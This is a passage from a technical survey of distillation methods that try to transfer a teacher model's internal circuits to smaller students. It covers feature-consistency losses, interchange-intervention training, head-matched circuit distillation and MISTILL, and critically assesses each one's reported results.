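Minitron was trained without feature matching, according to Haskins and Adams. Its developers removed half of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and trained the remainder by output distillation on 94 billion tokens. Haskins and Adams didn't trace its circuits, but its alignment scores are the highest of any pair. So the scores aren't evidence that feature matching brings a student closer to its teacher. They aren't good evidence against it either, because the pairs also differ in size, architecture and training data.

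All three students depend more on single components than their teachers do. The table shows how much, on average, removing a component reduces the margin on the number task, with 95% confidence intervals for the students.

| Pair | Teacher | Twice the teacher's | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 12.2% (6.4–18.8) |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 12.5% | 16.9% (10.7–23.5) |
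| Llama and Minitron | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% (1.6–2.9) |

Each student has half as many layers as its teacher. If the same total reliance were spread over half as many components, the average would double. For BERT and Llama, twice the teacher's average lies within the student's interval, and for GPT-2 it lies just below the interval. Much of the extra reliance could therefore come from having fewer layers, in which case a network of the same size trained without a teacher would show it too.

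### Controls for the copied layers

Neither study can separate the effects of feature matching, output distillation and copied layers, because each student has a fixed combination of them. Training four new students of GPT-2 would separate these effects. Three would start from the same copied layers and train on the same text. The first would use only next-word prediction, the second would add output distillation, and the third would also add the cosine feature-matching loss. The fourth would use all three losses but start from random weights.

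A specific test is whether each student keeps the function of the surviving number head, L4H1, which finds the next number. If L4H1 still does this in the first student, copying is enough to preserve the function without a teacher's outputs or features. If it does so only in the third, the cosine loss is responsible. In the fourth student, the function could appear in any head, so finding it would require intervening on all of them. If no component found the next number but the student could still continue the sequence, distillation would have transferred the answers without this step.

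For the name task, one could track the student's copies of the name movers and of the heads that feed them during training. If all of them lost their function within the first few thousand steps, the likely cause would be the removal of the layers between them. If they lost it gradually, next-word prediction may have provided too little training signal to preserve a circuit that few sentences need. A loss on the last hidden state would help only if the text contained enough sentences that require choosing between two names, because the student can match that state on other text without making such a choice. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest matching middle layers or attention, or using losses designed around circuits, but they consider it an open question whether any of these would preserve the name circuit in a shallower student.

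## Training losses that target what a component does

Losses like those Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest already exist for other networks and tasks. An ordinary matching loss compares what two layers contain, and the methods below also compare how that content affects the rest of the network, which is the second of the four steps.

### Passing student features through the teacher

*Function-Consistent Feature Distillation* (Liu, Kan and colleagues, 2023) points out that squared distance weights errors in all directions equally, even though some errors affect the output of later layers more than others. In its example, a teacher network computes two numbers, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and outputs $m_1^4 + 5m_2^2$. On one input both numbers are 4, so the output is 336. Students with (3, 4) and (4, 3) are equally far from the teacher's features, but the teacher's last step turns these pairs into 161 and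 301, respectively.

Trained networks are also more sensitive to feature changes in some directions than in others. Liu and colleagues moved the features of a CIFAR-100 classifier a fixed distance in random directions. Accuracy fell by 24.4% when they always chose the most damaging of 512 directions, and by 10.7% when they chose the least damaging.

Their method therefore combines three losses at each matched layer. Let $h_t$ and $h_s$ be the teacher's and student's features at that layer, $r$ a learned projector from student to teacher features, and $q$ a learned projector from teacher to student features. When features $h$ enter at the matched layer, $T_l(h)$ is the teacher's activation at a later stage $l$ (the last stage is its output), and $T(h)$ and $S(h)$ are the final outputs of the teacher and student.

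$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \|h_t - r(h_s)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{2} = \sum_{l} d\big(T_l(h_t),\, T_l(r(h_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{3} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(T(h_t)\,\|\,S(q(h_t))\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is ordinary feature matching. $\mathcal{L}_2$ passes the student's features through the teacher's later layers and compares the results with the teacher's, using squared distance at the intermediate stages and KL divergence at the output. $\mathcal{L}_3$ passes the teacher's features through the student's later layers and compares the output with the teacher's. Together, $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ apply model stitching in both directions, using it for training instead of measurement.

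In the earlier XOR example, the student holds $(a, b, s)$ but answers from the shortcut $s$. A stitch from student to teacher works, so $\mathcal{L}_2$ is zero. The reverse stitch fails, which makes $\mathcal{L}_3$ nonzero. $\mathcal{L}_3$ therefore penalises the student's reliance on the shortcut, while feature matching and output distillation do not.

A student with spare capacity could still get round this loss. Suppose that $q$ sets $s$ to −1, a value that never occurs in the student's own activations. The student's later layers could then return $s$ whenever it is 0 or 1, and compute $a$ XOR $b$ whenever it is −1. This student can use the teacher's features but doesn't do so when it runs by itself. Training may not produce such a contrived solution, but the later layers could distinguish the two cases, because features that cross between the networks have a different distribution from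 native ones. Liu and colleagues had to keep separate normalisation statistics for each route because shared ones spoiled the predictions.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three students of a ResNet32x4 teacher, which scores 79.42%.

| Losses added to labels and output distillation | ResNet8x4 | ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.77% | 74.19% | 75.42% |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ | 75.89% | 76.77% | 76.49% |
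| $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ | 75.93% | 76.73% | 77.35% |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ | 76.32% | 77.92% | 78.02% |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ | 76.62% | 77.19% | 77.43% |
| All three | 76.62% | 78.12% | 78.18% |

Adding the two new losses to feature matching gains between 0.7 and 1.7 points. With the whole method, a MobileNetV2 student with a ResNet50 teacher reached 71.00%, compared with 64.60% without a teacher. FitNets did worse than no distillation for this pair.

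Liu and colleagues keep $\mathcal{L}_1$ because many different features can lead to the same output, so a loss on outputs alone constrains the student too little. The stitching experiments of Balogh and Jelasity support this concern, since maps trained only to produce the right answer tended to give the receiving layers abnormal activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* similarly describes comparing only outputs as too loose and comparing only features as too strict, because the latter ignores which directions the next layers use. Drawing on Liu and colleagues, the paper instead compares the activations of all the later layers up to the penultimate one.

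Liu and colleagues tested whether their students' features had become more like the teacher's in function. They trained extra classifiers on the teacher's features at two depths, then fed them the students' projected features. At the deeper point, the classifier scored 78.37% on the teacher's features. On ShuffleNetV2's features, it scored 73.80% after feature matching and 76.96% with the new losses. The student's layer therefore carries more of the information that a classifier trained on the teacher's features uses. But the test bypasses the student's later layers, so it doesn't show whether they use those features. None of the three losses constrains how the student computes the features.

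*OPMD* applies a similar idea to language models by feeding a teacher's hidden states into a frozen copy of the student. It compares the student with this hybrid on text the student generated, so the match covers inputs the student will receive in use.

### Swapping activations in both networks

Liu and colleagues compare the networks only on features that real inputs produce. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one that planted cues in images) train the student on interchange interventions. Each training step works as follows:

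1. Pick two sentences, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a layer of the student and some token positions. A fixed alignment gives the corresponding teacher layer or layers.
2. Run the teacher on $x_1$ and save its activations at those places. Then run it on $x_2$, overwrite the same places with the saved values, and record its output.
3. Do the same in the student with the student's own activations.
4. Change the student's weights so that its output after the swap moves towards the teacher's output after the swap.

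In their illustration, $x_2$ is "I ate some" followed by a blank, and $x_1$ is "The water", a blank and "solid". The swap puts the state of "water" in the place of "ate". If the teacher then fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad", training moves the student towards "pizza". Writing $S(x_2; x_1)$ and $T(x_2; x_1)$ for the outputs after a swap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x_1, x_2} \text{CE}\big(T(x_2; x_1),\; S(x_2; x_1)\big)$$

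where CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two outputs are equal.

This loss needs no projector, because each network receives only its own activations. The student can encode a feature in any way, provided that moving the feature from one input to another has the same effect as in the teacher. The loss therefore constrains how the student uses a feature but barely constrains the geometry of its activations, while a CKA loss does the reverse. Jacobian matching compares responses to tiny changes in the input, whereas this loss compares responses to swaps inside the network, which can be large.

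How much of a layer each swap replaces determines what the loss can detect. On the input (0, 1), both XOR networks output 1. If the swap copies only $a$ from the input (1, 1), the teacher computes 1 XOR 1 and outputs 0. The student outputs 1 because $s$ is still 1, so the loss exposes the shortcut. If the swap replaces the whole layer, it also copies $s$, so both networks give their output for (1, 1) and the loss is zero. Swapping a whole layer always has this result, so only partial swaps test how a network combines its features.

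Wu and colleagues swapped 30% of the tokens at one layer. This tests how the student combines information from different tokens, but not how it uses different features of the same token, because each swap moves the token's entire hidden state, including any shortcut stored there.

They added the loss to DistilBERT's recipe and trained students of BERT, initialized with copied layers, on about 100 million tokens. They tried three alignments. The full alignment pairs every student layer with a group of teacher layers, the middle alignment pairs only the middle layers, and the late alignment pairs the student's first two layers with two layers near the teacher's end. In the table, lower perplexity and higher GLUE scores are better.

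| Student | Perplexity, three layers | GLUE, three layers | Perplexity, six layers | GLUE, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT's recipe | 29.51 | 67.42 | 15.69 | 75.80 |
| With swaps, middle | 26.04 | 69.30 | 14.32 | 76.71 |
| With swaps, late | 25.97 | 69.01 | 14.93 | 76.80 |
| With swaps, full | 24.85 | 69.36 | 13.59 | 76.67 |

Swaps improved every score, but on GLUE the choice of alignment made almost no difference, even though the late alignment ties the student's earliest layers to some of the teacher's last. This resembles the experiment in which reversed layers still helped BERT students, and it raises the same doubt about what the student has learned. Each swap also gives the student another teacher output to imitate, so some of the gain may come from the extra training signal. Testing swaps with a randomly chosen alignment would show how much.

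Wu and colleagues report task scores and perplexity but no swaps on held-out sentences, so their results don't show that the students respond to swaps as BERT does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced this kind of training, provides a suitable measure called interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which a network produces the output that the intended mechanism would produce. In one example, a tiny network computes logical AND correctly on every input but produces the intended output after only 81.25% of swaps. After one training update on swaps, it does so for all of them.

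*InterpBench* (2024) points out that this training never intervenes on parts of a network outside the alignment. Those parts can affect the output even when the score is perfect, meaning that the aligned parts respond correctly to every swap. The paper proposes a stricter form of training to prevent this. The middle and late alignments leave out most of a six-layer student.

### Pairing heads and aligning their outputs

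Swapping whole hidden states doesn't single out the components that matter for a task. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) train only the student's circuit for one task, matching it head by head to the teacher's. The teacher is Llama 3 8B, and the students are the 1B and 3B versions.

The main task is entity tracking. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes and completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the". Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.14. Wadhwa and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher on arithmetic, which earlier research had found to strengthen this circuit. The other task, theory of mind, tests whether the model can tell what a character in a story believes, for example about an object that someone moved while the character was away.

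The method has three stages:

1. Use patching to find the attention heads that carry out the task in each network.
2. Ablate each of these heads in turn and record the network's accuracy without it. Pair every student head with the teacher head whose ablation has the most similar effect.
3. Train only the student's circuit heads, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(1 - \text{CKA}(K_s, K_t)\big)$$

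$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy with the teacher's answers as labels. $K_s$ and $K_t$ are tables of similarities between examples, computed from the last-token outputs of the student's head and the teacher's head, respectively. Training changes only 11–15% of the student's heads.

The table gives each student's accuracy on both tasks. In every row from "Task loss, circuit heads" to "Task loss and matched heads", training updates the same weights.

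| Training | Entities, 1B | Entities, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Task loss, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Task loss, circuit heads | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Matched heads, no task loss | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Task loss and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Task loss and whole-layer CKA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
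| Task loss and matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The teacher itself | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Matching heads gave the best student in every column. Its lead over whole-layer matching was statistically significant except for the 3B student on beliefs. But the significance tests compare two trained models on the same questions, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained.

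Matching the heads without a task loss hardly helped on entities and hurt performance on beliefs. One likely reason is that CKA ignores rotations. Training can rotate a head's output while raising its CKA with the teacher's, and the layers that receive this output are mostly frozen, so they can't adjust. The student's heads then carry features more like the teacher's, but the rest of the student can't use them unless training also includes a task loss.

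High accuracy after circuit distillation is also not by itself evidence that the accuracy came from the teacher's circuit. Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B model directly on the arithmetic data, without head matching, and it scored 0.83 on entities, slightly more than the best distilled student. In another set of students, labeled "GOAT-style" after that dataset, the 3B student scored 0.77 with head matching, compared with 0.76 with the task loss.

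### Equal effects and equal roles

Two attention heads can matter equally for a task but do different things. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing between the names Mary and John, some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. The method pairs a student head with a teacher head when removing each lowers accuracy by the same amount, so it can pair a detector in the student with a copier in the teacher. Training then makes the detector's output resemble the copier's.

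The formula for the pairing makes this more likely. Let $P_s$ be the student's accuracy, and let $P_s^{-h}$ and $P_t^{-k}$ be the accuracies without student head $h$ and teacher head $k$. Wadhwa and colleagues measure both effects from the student's accuracy, so the difference between them is

$$\big|(P_s - P_s^{-h}) - (P_s - P_t^{-k})\big| = \big|P_t^{-k} - P_s^{-h}\big|$$

The student's accuracy cancels out of the formula, which therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two networks equally accurate. If removing a head from the 3B student has no effect, the student's accuracy stays at 0.72. The best match for that head is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.72. If the code follows the formula, the method can pair a student head that has no effect on accuracy with one of the teacher's most important heads.

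Another approach learns the correspondence between components instead of inferring it from their ablations. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) trains a map that converts importance scores for a smaller model's components into scores for a larger model's, so that the resulting circuit reproduces the larger model's behaviour. The method worked best from Llama 3 1B to 3B and less well for larger gaps in size and for Qwen 2.5. It hasn't solved the problem of pairing components, but it optimises for the circuit's function, which equal ablation effects only approximate.

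Circuit distillation also requires a student that already has a weak version of the ability, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, because ablations can't reveal a circuit for an ability the student lacks. Before any training, the 3B student's circuit scored 0.70 with all other heads ablated, close to the full student's 0.72. Training raised this to 0.79, so the method strengthened a circuit that was already there. DistilGPT-2, which prefers the wrong name in sentences about Mary and John, would be a much harder case.

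### Signs of transfer in the 1B student

Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1B student's internals on entity prompts held out from training. The table shows four of their measurements.

| Measurement | Before training | Task loss | Task loss and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of matched pairs | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Share of the 20 most important heads in the circuit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
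| Rank correlation of head effects with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA shows little more than that training met its target, and CKA is an easy target to meet.

The attention figures are better evidence, because the loss contained no attention maps. In the teacher, heads called value fetchers attend from the last token to the object in the queried box, and the corresponding student heads came to attend more to that object. However, the figures cover only three teacher-student pairs of heads, which Wadhwa and colleagues chose because both heads in each pair were among the most important in their networks. A loss on a head's output also indirectly affects its attention, because the output is an average weighted by that attention.

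The share of important heads inside the circuit isn't evidence of transfer. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that 18 of the 20 most important heads belong to the circuit after matching, compared with 16 after training on the task loss alone. But all 20 belonged to it before training, so training lowered the number in both cases, though by less with matching.

The rank correlation is the strongest causal evidence in the study. The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the effect of one component along a chosen route, to measure how much each head directly affects the answer. They then checked whether the student heads with the largest effects were paired with the teacher heads with the largest effects. They often were, with a correlation of 0.55. But with only 34 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.75, which includes the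 0.27 achieved with the task loss alone.

The starting value of 0.18 shows that, before training, the paired heads' effects were barely related by this causal measure, even though the method had paired them because their ablations had similar effects. Training seems to have created most of the correspondence. This favours transfer, since the student's heads became more like their assigned partners, but it also suggests that training with a different pairing might have produced a similar correspondence. The causal check includes no student with randomly paired heads, which could have shown whether heads take on the importance of any partner they are assigned.

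The correlation still compares how much heads matter, not what they do. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated only the first stage of the path patching, which covers heads that act directly on the output. They didn't test whether the heads that supply information to those heads work the same way in the student as in the teacher, so the third step is unresolved even for this circuit.

### Why random pairs do harm and reversed layers do not

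With random pairing, the 3B student's accuracy on entities fell from 0.72 before training to 0.63. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, however, BERT students with reversed or shuffled layers usually did better than students without matching. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

- **Overlap between targets.** BERT's layers have much in common, so even the wrong one is a partly useful target. A head's output contains only that head's contribution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because before training the matched heads were hardly more alike (a CKA of 0.37) than unmatched ones (0.30 to 0.35).
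- **Freedom to adapt.** Yu and colleagues trained the whole student, so other parts could compensate for a bad target. In circuit distillation most of the student is frozen. If a head gives up its old job to imitate an unrelated one, few others can take over.
- **An ability to lose.** The Llama student could already track entities. BERT students with random starting weights had no such ability for matching to damage. The closest comparison is the nine-layer BERT student, which began with three quarters of its teacher's layers. There, reversed matching lowered accuracy on MNLI by one point compared with no matching.
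- **The weight of the loss.** The formula adds up the CKA terms instead of averaging them, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With 34 pairs at a CKA of about 0.35, these terms start at $0.5 \times 34 \times 0.65 \approx 11$. Guessing evenly among seven objects gives a task loss of only $\log 7 \approx 1.9$. A wrong pairing can therefore overwhelm the task. Whole-layer matching has only 13 terms in the 1B student, so its comparison with matched heads isn't quite even either.

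Freezing weights seems the most important of these problems, since it makes the others harder to repair, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. One could repeat the random pairing with all the weights trainable and a smaller $\lambda$. If the harm disappeared, the cause would have been the training set-up rather than a need for the correct pairing.

The random-pairing control rules out one explanation of the gains, that any CKA loss on heads helps by regularising the student. It doesn't establish that the matched heads have the same roles, because a pairing only has to do better than random to pass.

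### Guiding attention where the teacher decides

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) uses a newer method that does not pair heads. It studies models that read hospital discharge summaries and assign diagnosis codes. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, writes each code one token at a time, so it makes each decision at a single token. Eight of its 1,600 attention heads account for much of the choice of a code's first letter. Ablating them removes 62% of the model's preference for that letter, and copying their outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary restores 67% of it.

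The method, MISTILL, trains a student on the teacher's written reasoning and adds a loss at the tokens where the teacher makes its decision. For each network, it averages attention over the 40 most important heads, weighted by importance, and sums the result over each stretch of text. The loss trains the student's totals to match the teacher's. A further term ties this attention to the heads' contribution to the decision. Because the loss compares only averages, individual student heads don't need to be paired with teacher heads.

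Saha Roy tested the students with interventions that were not part of the loss. After training, he again identified each student's own 40 most important heads and copied their outputs into another patient's summary. The table shows how much of the original preference between two similar codes this restored.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.788 |
| Teacher's text | 0.476 | 0.839 |
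| Teacher's text and MISTILL | 0.771 | 0.872 |
| MISTILL at random positions | 0.304 | 0.631 |

The loss moved SmolLM3-3B's score most of the way to the teacher's 0.847. Training attention at the wrong positions left both students worse than no training, much as random pairing did in the Llama students. Replacing the teacher's important heads with unselected ones also removed the gain in SmolLM3-3B. Neither student became detectably better at coding than one trained only on the teacher's text at the same numerical precision.

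This measure shows how much a decision depends on a few heads, but not whether those heads work like the teacher's. Some of the controls suggest that they don't have to. When the loss acted on the 40 SmolLM3-3B heads that most opposed the right choice, recovery was 0.84, at least as high as when it acted on the heads that favoured that choice. Most of the heads that were important after training had also been important before it, whichever heads the loss acted on.

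Saha Roy also examined summaries in which human coders had marked the evidence for each diagnosis. Heads in the MISTILL students attended more to this evidence than heads in students trained on the teacher's text alone. But deleting the evidence weakened the MISTILL students' decisions at most slightly more than the other students' decisions. The MISTILL students had learned to attend where the teacher does, but Saha Roy does not claim that they had copied the teacher's algorithm.
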